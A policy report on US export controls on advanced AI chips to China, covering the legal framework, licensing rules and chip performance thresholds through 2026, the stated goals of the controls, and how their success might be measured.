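# US export controls on AI chips: their goals and how to measure them

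## How the controls work and what they cover

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government license before sending advanced AI processors to China and certain other countries. They also cover the memory used with those processors, and the machines and software for making them. The US Commerce Department released the first set of rules on October 7, 2022, and has changed them repeatedly since then, sometimes to tighten them and sometimes to allow exports of particular chips. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), traces the policy back to 2018, when Washington began tightening limits on what individual Chinese technology companies could buy. The 2022 rules went further by covering a whole class of chips for all of China.

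### Who makes the rules

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the President regulate exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military applications, to restrict those that could add significantly to another country's military potential. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List, a catalog of goods, software and technology in which every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, explains that the State Department licenses weapons exports and the Treasury runs financial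 sanctions.

BIS can act quickly because the 2018 act exempts it from the usual federal requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments before issuing a rule. Most of the chip rules came out as "interim final rules", which bind companies while BIS is still collecting comments. BIS does not always write the text itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November 2026 rule, credits that rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because, under a 2026 executive order, that term has replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the rules.

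### Licenses and how officials decide on them

A license is permission from BIS for a particular transaction: these goods, from this exporter, to this recipient, for this use. Before applying, an exporter has to work out whether it needs one. It starts by asking whether the item falls under the regulations at all. A great many items do, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns readers that this alone does not mean that an item needs a license. The need arises from one of four kinds of control, which CSIS sorts as follows:

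- List-based controls apply to items on the Commerce Control List, depending on where they are going.
- End-user controls apply to particular recipients, whatever they are buying.
- End-use controls apply to particular purposes, such as making advanced chips or weapons of mass destruction.
- Services controls apply to the work of American people and companies. Since October 2022 an American engineer has needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American goods are involved.

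Sending an Nvidia H100 to a university in Shanghai requires a license because of the type of chip and its destination. An ordinary laptop processor can be sold to most buyers in China without a license, but selling it to Huawei, the telecommunications company, requires a license.

The outcome of an application depends a great deal on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve the export. Some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), but BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still consider and approve individual applications. Under "case-by-case review", BIS and the other reviewing agencies decide each application on its own facts without starting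 from refusal, though they can still refuse it.

The difference matters most for Nvidia's H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to a list of conditions. Exporters still need a license. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default. An H200 going from the United States to a customer in China can now get case-by-case review, but the same chip for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

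### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan. A chip could therefore go from the factory to a Chinese buyer without entering the United States, but several provisions bring it under US law.

The regulations cover everything located in the United States, and all goods of American origin wherever they are. They also cover foreign-made goods if controlled American parts or software make up more than a certain share of their value. The usual limit is 25%, but it is 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries and zero for some sensitive equipment. The most important provision for chips is the foreign direct product rule. It covers goods made abroad as the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, including goods from a plant whose major equipment is itself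 such a product.

This rule has several versions for different situations. The basic version applies to an item only if it passes two tests: it must have been produced in a way the rule specifies (the "product scope"), and it must be going to a place on the relevant list (the "country scope"). Advanced chips pass the product test easily, because chip designers rely on American design software and factories everywhere rely on American machines. CSIS judges that "effectively all chips on earth" count as American in origin under the definition BIS adopted in December 2024 for its controls on chipmaking equipment.

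In 2020, BIS extended the rule to any firm that used American technology or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. In October 2022, it extended the rule to cover advanced computing chips and supercomputers. The version for advanced computing chips now applies regardless of the chip's destination. BIS kept this worldwide reach when it revised the regulations in November 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

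The controls also apply after the first sale. They cover "reexports", which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. American allies have little like this, and CSIS found that none of them had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

### The Entity List and Country Group D:5

The Entity List is the main tool for controlling sales to particular buyers. It names foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government believes are acting, or are likely to act, against its national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a license to supply them. The list includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a leading Chinese chipmaker. BIS added another 140 companies in December 2024.

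Companies can get around a list of names by reorganizing. In November 2020, Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly transferred some research teams and advanced technology with it. BIS did not list Honor, so American firms could resume partnerships with it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules repeatedly refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

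Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere, such as a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore. Some exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied after later changes to the regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it did. The guidance concerned companies that receive chips, and the November 2026 rule added data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies.

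### What an AI chip does

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. To use the model, a computer repeatedly multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results. An AI chip is a processor that can do thousands of these calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first developed to draw images on screens.

An AI chip's usefulness depends partly on its processor and memory. The processor does the arithmetic. The memory holds the model's weights and data, and must deliver them fast enough to keep the processor busy. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking layers of memory and place right next to the processor. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes per second of traditional memory. In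 2023, nearly all HBM came from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

The third part is the links between chips. The largest models need thousands of chips working on one job, and those chips have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia calls its fast chip-to-chip connection NVLink.

How much each of these parts matters depends on the task. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. Developers run huge amounts of data through the model, and the chips adjust its weights a little each time. Because many chips share the work and must keep their weights synchronized, training depends heavily on processor speed and on the links between chips. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a question put to a chatbot. The chips produce the answer one fragment of text at a time and must read the weights from memory again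 for each fragment, so memory speed often limits how fast they can produce the answer. "Compute" means the computing power available for training or inference.

### The chips that recur

The October 2022 rules restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The H100 is newer and faster, and analysts often use it as a unit of computing power. Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and the H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cut the speed of their links to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. This put them under the limits then in force. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 to develop its language models.

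BIS brought the A800 and H800 under the controls in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed new chips for China. The main one was the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which suits it to inference. AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, has a comparable chip for China, the MI308.

The H200 is different because Nvidia did not design it for China. It has the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it in China, it was the company's second-best AI chip. AMD's MI325X falls under the same policy.

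Blackwell is the chip generation after the H200. Its main data-center chips are too fast to qualify under the January 2026 rule, so the presumption of denial still applies to them. Congress may put a ban into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add a ban of at least 18 months to the annual defense bill.

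BIS also considers Huawei's Ascend AI chips, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's, subject to US export controls. In May 2025 it concluded that Huawei had developed them in violation of those controls and warned that using them would also be a violation.

### The rules by date

The government has made some changes since 2022 without publishing a rule in the Federal Register, its official journal. It imposed the April 2025 license requirement for the H20 through a demand on Nvidia, and sales resumed that summer after it approved licenses. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it.

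| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip controls | Required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China, including the A100 and H100, and for equipment to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Update of the chip controls | Added the A800 and H800, and covered Chinese companies' offices in other countries |
| December 2024 | Memory controls | Restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and widened the foreign direct product rule |
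| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Set out a worldwide licensing system with three groups of countries, and controls on the weights of some AI models |
| April 2025 | H20 license demand | Required Nvidia to get a license before selling the H20 in China |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule dropped | BIS announced that it would not enforce the January rule |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales resumed | BIS approved sales of the H20 and MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds |
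| January 2026 | H200 rule | Moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Required licenses for chips in data centers abroad that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, and for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |

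## What the controls are meant to achieve

American officials, companies and researchers have given six main reasons for controlling exports of AI chips:

- keeping the chips out of China's military, intelligence and weapons programs
- holding a lead over China in AI
- keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software
- protecting American companies' sales and American customers' supply of chips
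- gaining bargaining power with Beijing
- gaining time to make AI safe, or slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities

Most people in the debate hold several of these aims at once. They have stated their aims in rules, speeches, interviews and position papers, which do not all carry the same weight. In a rule's preamble (the text before the legal provisions), BIS has to give national security or foreign policy reasons that fit the export control law. A cabinet secretary on television can speak more freely, but may be addressing investors or the Chinese government.

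### Military, intelligence and weapons uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first chip controls in its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, by describing how it believed China was using advanced chips and supercomputers. According to BIS, the armed forces used them to speed up planning, logistics and decisions, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. Weapons designers used them for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also said the state used AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

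BIS could have served this aim alone by blocking only sales to the military and its suppliers. It already had 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List for such reasons, including four that it connected with supercomputers for nuclear weapons work. It went further because of what American officials call military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's effort to remove barriers between civilian research and companies on one side and the defense industry on the other. BIS wrote that this makes it harder to tell which goods are for restricted uses. It was discussing the license requirement for Americans who support chip production in China, which applies even if they cannot find out what the chips are for. The same reasoning supports controlling a whole class of chips, whoever the buyer is.

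Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, finds this unconvincing. *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* argues that every country's armed forces try to use civilian technology. Writing in early 2026, Triolo saw no evidence that any military was using an advanced generative AI model that gave it a decisive new capability. This means the military case for restricting the largest AI models rested mostly on a forecast. Triolo's observation does not contradict BIS, which was writing in 2022 about supercomputers, weapons simulation and surveillance.

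### A lead in chips and in AI

Three weeks before BIS released the first controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

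Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before. A government satisfied with a two-generation lead would let China buy chips a quarter as fast as the best ones, and would raise the limit with every new generation. If it froze the limit instead, after two more generations China could buy chips only a sixteenth as fast as the best.

Sullivan's reason was that computing is a "foundational" technology, so progress in it drives progress in many other fields, including weapons. He also said Western restrictions had forced Russia's military to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that controls could be more than preventive and could, over time, "degrade" an adversary's battlefield abilities.

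Supporters of the controls now often apply the idea to AI itself. When BIS issued its remote access rule in November 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Triolo describes a stronger version of the argument, that the first country to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage. Triolo considers that advantage theoretical, and cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, for the view that the controls were never designed to maintain American technological dominance.

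A lead in chips may also fail to produce a lead in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London research institute, describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. It gives three reasons why controls alone will largely fail at this:

- Smugglers get around them.
- Developers can improve models through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did, without having the best chips.
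- Much of the benefit of AI depends on how quickly companies put it to use.

The last reason raises the question of how to define a lead in AI. A country could have the best model and still gain less from AI than a rival that uses slightly weaker models more widely. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but objects to relying on the controls alone.

*Chips, China and Choke Points*, a 2025 law review article by Steinfeld, treats slowing China's AI and weapons development as the aim of the controls. It argues that they may work against this aim by giving the Chinese government and Chinese companies more reason to invest in their own technology. If this is right, the US lead could grow for some years and then shrink.

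### How the official purpose changed from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it was restricting China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, intelligence and surveillance. Its remote access rule of November 2026 gave a more direct purpose, which was to undermine the ability of companies from D:5 countries to train advanced AI models on American chips.

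BIS still cites military danger, but now as a later consequence of a company training a model, which could then support military or intelligence work. Its examples include cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, disinformation and the development of more effective weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. They do not include surveillance of citizens, which was prominent in 2022. The 2026 purpose directly covers a commercial AI developer with no known military customers, whereas in 2022 BIS needed the argument about military-civil fusion to explain why such a company mattered.

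The newer rule also lets data centers abroad run commercial recommender systems for Chinese companies, such as those that choose products or posts to show to users, without triggering the new license requirement. BIS considers this use harmless, and would have no reason to exempt it if it only wanted to minimize China's computing power. BIS also reviews applications under the new data center control case by case, whereas in 2022 it applied a presumption of denial to most chip applications.

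The law firm Morrison Foerster sees all the rules since 2022 as part of one long-term effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. This outside interpretation fits the change in wording, but it fits less well with the press release for the same rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security also committed the United States to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

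### Dependence on American chips

Some officials want Chinese companies to keep buying American chips, but not the best ones. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, explained this on CNBC in July 2025, after the administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. According to Quartz, he said China was quite capable of building its own chips, and the United States should stay one step ahead of what China can build so that Chinese companies "keep buying our chips". He wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

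The argument depends on switching between chips being hard. Developers write and tune their software for a particular maker's chips, so the more they build on Nvidia's, the more work they would have to redo to move to Huawei's. Meanwhile, Huawei has fewer customers, and so less money and feedback to help it improve. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the competitive side of the case on the same day. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reported that he wanted to withhold the latest chips but take market share from Huawei. The policy also suited Nvidia.

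Lutnick said that China would get only the "fourth best" American chip. This brings back the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected, because the fourth best improves each time Nvidia releases a better chip. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has proposed a version based on time. Its December 2025 paper, *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, suggests letting American chipmakers accept Chinese orders for any new chip after a fixed wait of, for example, 6 or 12 months.

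The main difficulty is that Beijing can influence whether China becomes dependent. *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting and that China told its technology companies to stop ordering the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a more careful policy since then, citing reports that Beijing approves some imports and sometimes makes companies buy Chinese chips as well. Tang and Tran think imported H200s may therefore serve as a "temporary bridge" until China can make enough chips of its own. ITIF itself considers permanent dependence unrealistic and argues only for delaying China's independence.

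### American sales and supply

ITIF also argues for protecting American chipmakers' revenue. Designing a new chip costs a great deal before any are sold, so a company with a larger market can spread that cost over more units and spend more on the next design. On this view, sales to China pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead, and they deny Chinese chipmakers a protected home market to grow in.

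The government has also sought revenue from chip sales. Besides its share of the H20 proceeds, it required H200s in 2026 to pass through a US testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China so that it could charge a 25% tariff. ITIF objects to such charges and thinks the government should raise money through ordinary taxes.

Protecting the American supply of AI chips can mean selling fewer abroad, because factories can make only so many and American cloud companies and AI developers want the same ones. The licensing terms for the H200 therefore require exporters to certify that sales to China will not materially delay American orders. Nvidia's shareholders and an American AI company waiting for chips can both say they want to protect American industry, yet disagree about whether a shipment to China should be allowed.

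### Bargaining with Beijing

A government can also offer to lift export controls in exchange for concessions. According to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025), Lutnick connected the renewed H20 sales with a deal over rare earth magnets. China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements and for magnets in April 2025, and Triolo notes that all American missile guidance systems contain such magnets. The administration also began requiring licenses for exports of chip design software in May 2025, then lifted those restrictions in July. After these reversals, ITIF found it unclear whether the policies were meant to serve as bargaining chips, raise revenue or maintain American leadership in semiconductors.

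China has bargaining power too. Triolo argues that the American controls pushed Beijing into building a serious export control system of its own, which will constrain Washington for a decade. Fear of retaliation has already influenced decisions about chips. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, from November 2026, cites a Washington Post report that President Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue further restrictions, but Lutnick had resisted because he feared a trade war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized Lutnick for being too soft. Trump said he understood both sides and that acting could cause "a blow-up with China". The day after the US government announced the remote access rule, China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and promised "necessary measures".

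### Time for safety

The remaining argument is that AI itself could be dangerous, whoever builds it. A future model might help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and limiting chips could delay the point at which many groups can train such a model. A lead could also let the leading developers slow down and test their models carefully without a competitor overtaking them.

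Training the largest general models takes a great many chips, so restricting chips could plausibly affect who can train them. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (CNAS, 2024), a submission to BIS by researchers connected with the Center for a New American Security, estimated that a cost-effective training run for a cutting-edge model needed thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips. But the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability falls as algorithms improve, so chip controls can delay a capability more easily than they can prevent it.

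Supporters of the controls often argue both that they improve safety and that they help the United States keep its lead in AI. Triolo reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, supports the controls partly because "democratic AI" must triumph over "autocratic AI". This argument for an American lead leaves open how the United States should use it. If American developers use all the time it gives them to build more powerful models sooner, they may extend their lead without gaining any time for safety.

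### Where the goals conflict

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals, which a House committee made public in November, included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

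Suppose that Tencent had installed all 150,000. Someone who wants China to depend on American technology would consider this a success, because Tencent's engineers would keep writing software for American chips and Huawei would lose a large customer. The chipmakers' revenue would also rise. But someone who wants the largest possible US lead in AI would object, because a major Chinese company would have gained a great deal of computing power. So would someone concerned mainly with military use, because the Defense Department has identified Tencent as having ties to the Chinese military. Even ITIF, which generally favors sales, would ban them for companies on the department's list of Chinese military companies.

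Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 policy does badly on both main goals. It helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, and it does not appear to have changed China's drive to replace American chips. Their conclusion is an expert judgment about the policy's design, based on press reports and discussions with a working group. They reached it in February 2026, when the licensing rule was a month old and its results could not yet be measured.

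The House Select Committee on the CCP has tried to find a policy that serves both goals. In July 2025, it objected to renewed H20 sales because the chip was significantly better than anything Huawei or other Chinese companies could make (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). In a second letter in August, it proposed a "rolling technical threshold" with two conditions (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could sell China only chips at most marginally better than the best China could produce in commercial quantities, and the United States would hold China's total computing power to 10% of the American level.

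This is usefully specific, and it ties the limit to what China can already make, whereas Lutnick's "fourth best" depends on what Nvidia can make. But the two conditions could conflict. China's total includes the chips it produces itself, which Washington can influence only through controls on equipment and memory. If Chinese factories alone reached 10% of the American level, the United States would have to stop all its sales, and the committee would lose the dependence it also wanted.

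Bargaining also conflicts with the security goals because a control is useful in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to give it up. If officials believe that a chip would help China build weapons or overtake the United States in AI, they need to keep the control even if Beijing offers rare-earth magnets in return. If Washington trades some controls away, it will have a harder time persuading allies that the remaining ones are about security.

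### Cap, slow or shape

Tang and Tran write that the H200 decision added to the ambiguity about whether the United States wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its advance, or only shape the conditions under which it develops. They also ask what end state the controls should produce and how to measure success.

Capping, slowing and shaping China's progress are different policies. Capping means setting a level that China must not reach, such as the committee's 10%. Slowing means delaying China's progress while accepting that it will reach every level eventually. Shaping means accepting that progress but trying to influence whose chips China uses, where the data centers are and what conditions apply.

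Suppose a Chinese company releases a model as good as the best American model of a year earlier. If the aim was to cap Chinese capability below that level, the controls have failed. If the aim was to slow the growth of that capability, they may have worked, provided that the company would otherwise have been only six months behind. If the aim was to shape that capability, the model's quality is little evidence of success or failure, and the assessment would have to consider which chips the company used.

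People with different views of the controls have seen a need for clearer goals. The 2024 CNAS submission, which supported the controls, asked BIS for an explicit strategy so that its rules on chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud services and AI models would all serve the same goals. Almost two years later, ITIF, which was more favorable to exports, complained that the aims were unclear. The November 2026 rule partly clarifies them, since BIS said plainly that it wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. Yet in the same week, Bessent said that no further restrictions were needed on sales of older Nvidia chips to China.

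### What would count as failure

Each argument implies its own test, even where officials have not stated one.

| Goal | What to measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military, intelligence and weapons uses | Controlled chips held by the Chinese armed forces, weapons laboratories and their suppliers, and the systems they build with them | One of these organizations builds an important system using chips that the controls should have kept from it |
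| Hold the largest possible lead in AI | The capability gap in months, and China's compute as a share of America's | The lead is no larger than it would have been without the controls |
| Keep China dependent | The American share of new AI chips in China, and the share of Chinese developers who write for American chips | Chinese companies switch to domestic chips even when they can legally buy American ones |
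| Protect sales and supply | Chipmakers' revenue and research spending, and waiting times for American customers | Lost sales force companies to cut research, or sales to China delay American orders |
| Gain bargaining power | Concessions that Beijing makes in return for changes to the controls | Washington loosens a control and gets nothing lasting, or Beijing wins more with its own controls |
| Gain time for safety | How long dangerous capabilities take to spread, and what safety work developers do meanwhile | The capabilities spread just as quickly, or developers use the extra time only to build faster |

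Several of these tests require a comparison with what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. The capability gap might shrink even while the controls are working, if it would have shrunk faster without them. It might also grow for reasons unrelated to chips, such as a better training method at an American company. Similarly, if Nvidia's market share in China falls, the cause could be the American controls, Beijing's instructions to buyers or better chips from Huawei.

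### Licenses, computing power and results

The available measures also differ in how directly they track progress toward the goals. Output measures count the licenses the government grants or refuses, the companies it adds to the Entity List, and the shipments it seizes. They are the easiest to collect but the least direct measures of results. An approved license does not mean that a chip has arrived. Nvidia, for example, said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China although it still had approvals. A rise in seizures can mean that smuggling has increased or that customs officers have become better at finding it.

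A lack of restrictions is hard to interpret too. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese firms over the internet, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments all favored restrictions on the company but that only Commerce could impose them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Someone looking only at the Entity List could have concluded that the government did not suspect Megaspeed, but by Bessent's account the company was not listed because the departments disagreed.

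Intermediate measures track China's resources, above all the number and speed of its AI chips. These come closer to the aim of limiting Chinese AI, since a company without enough compute cannot train the largest models. But companies can use the same chips to train a new model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos, and better algorithms let them do more with each chip.

Outcome measures track what the controls are ultimately meant to change: how capable Chinese AI is, how much American companies can invest, and what China's armed forces can do. Capability is fairly easy to study because Chinese companies release models that outsiders can test. Military use is the hardest to observe, partly because armed forces keep their systems secret.

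Specialized models are also harder to control because they need fewer chips. According to the CNAS submission, models for tasks such as recognizing objects in images or steering robots needed only tens to hundreds of controlled chips in early 2024. Developers could also train many of them fairly cheaply on gaming graphics cards. A few hundred chips can fit in an ordinary computer room, which makes them easier to hide than a data center for the largest general models.

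Tang and Tran describe further obstacles inside China. Buyers can redirect chips after import, and shell companies can hide who is using them. The chips and the military use can also be in different places. A civilian company can train a model in its own data center and give a copy of the weights to the army, which can then run the model on other hardware. An inspector who visited the data center would find only a civilian company.

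Companies' ties to the military are easier to document than military use of their chips, and are often cited in place of evidence of such use. The Defense Department has identified Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent as having such ties, and BIS had approved chips for all four. Triolo objects that these are large consumer businesses, and finds no evidence that DeepSeek does direct work for the Chinese government, despite efforts by American think tanks to link it to the military. Counting the chips at companies the department has identified would show how much computing power the Chinese military might be able to use. To find out whether it has used any, American officials would need intelligence from inside those companies or the armed forces, which they could seldom publish.

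## Limits on the performance of a single chip

China's military use of AI chips is hard to observe, but anyone can check which chips the rules cover, because BIS publishes the limits and chipmakers publish their chips' specifications. Comparing the limits with the specifications shows which chips a company could sell in China without a license at a given time, and how far those chips trailed the best American ones. It does not show how many chips reached China or how buyers used them.

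### The October 2022 test

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions.

The speed measure multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it was working on. Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them in the same time. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The measure is 4,800 in both cases, whereas operations per second alone would make the chip look twice as fast at 8 bits.

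According to CSIS, BIS assumed that AI capability came from fast processors and the ability to network large numbers of them, and did not consider traffic between a processor and its memory.

### How the A800 and H800 passed

Since a restricted chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by failing either one. The A100 scored 4,992 for speed, 4% above the limit, so slowing its processor slightly would have been enough. The H100 scored about 15,800, so Nvidia would have had to cut its speed by about 70%. Slowing the links worked for both chips, and Nvidia did this to make the A800 and H800.

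The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. For the H800, the Congressional Research Service gives 400 and CSIS gives 300, both well under 600. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the processors as basically identical to the originals, although Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing often needs. AI models mostly use shorter numbers, so the H800 was as fast as the H100 for AI arithmetic.

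CSIS thinks BIS put too much weight on link speed, partly because manufacturers could sell chips with adjustable links and let customers speed them up later. The 2022 text addressed this to some extent by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate. Manufacturers could therefore avoid the license requirement by permanently slowing a chip's links, but not if software could restore the full speed.

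Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, criticized Nvidia for this kind of design. If a company redesigned a chip around a control threshold in a way that enabled AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But BIS took a year to issue a rule covering the A800 and H800.

### The October 2023 test

The new rule stopped using the transfer rate to determine which chips are restricted, the National Law Review (2023) reported. BIS wrote in one of its replies to public comments, published with the rule, that it had kept this test, but the revised entry for AI chips contains no transfer-rate limit.

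The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave the speed measure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a more exact formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Some chips can save time by skipping zeros in the data, but this extra speed does not count toward TPP.

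BIS changed the formula after companies complained that the 2022 rule had not defined an "operation". The old formula used the longest bit length among an operation's inputs and outputs. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results as 32-bit numbers, so engineers could not be sure which length to use. BIS now uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

It also added a second measure:

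Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits, and its area is measured in square millimeters. Only processor dies with modern, "non-planar" transistors count toward the area, so a designer cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

BIS used the two measures to define two levels of control, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a level if it meets the conditions in any one row.

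| Level | TPP | Performance density | Shipping a data-center chip to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Needs a license |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Needs a license |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Exporter must notify BIS first |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Exporter must notify BIS first |

For the lower level, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS of the planned sale, and BIS and the other agencies have 25 days to decide whether it can go ahead without a license. Exporters cannot use the exception for military buyers. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming cards, fall outside both levels if their TPP is under 4,800. Exporters can use the notification process for those with a higher TPP.

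### The sums for five chips

Nvidia's published speeds already count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so a chip's total processing performance is its published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 performs about 989 trillion, which gives about 15,800. The H20 performs 148 trillion, which gives 2,368.

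| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Passed because of slower links | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Passed because of slower links | Restricted |
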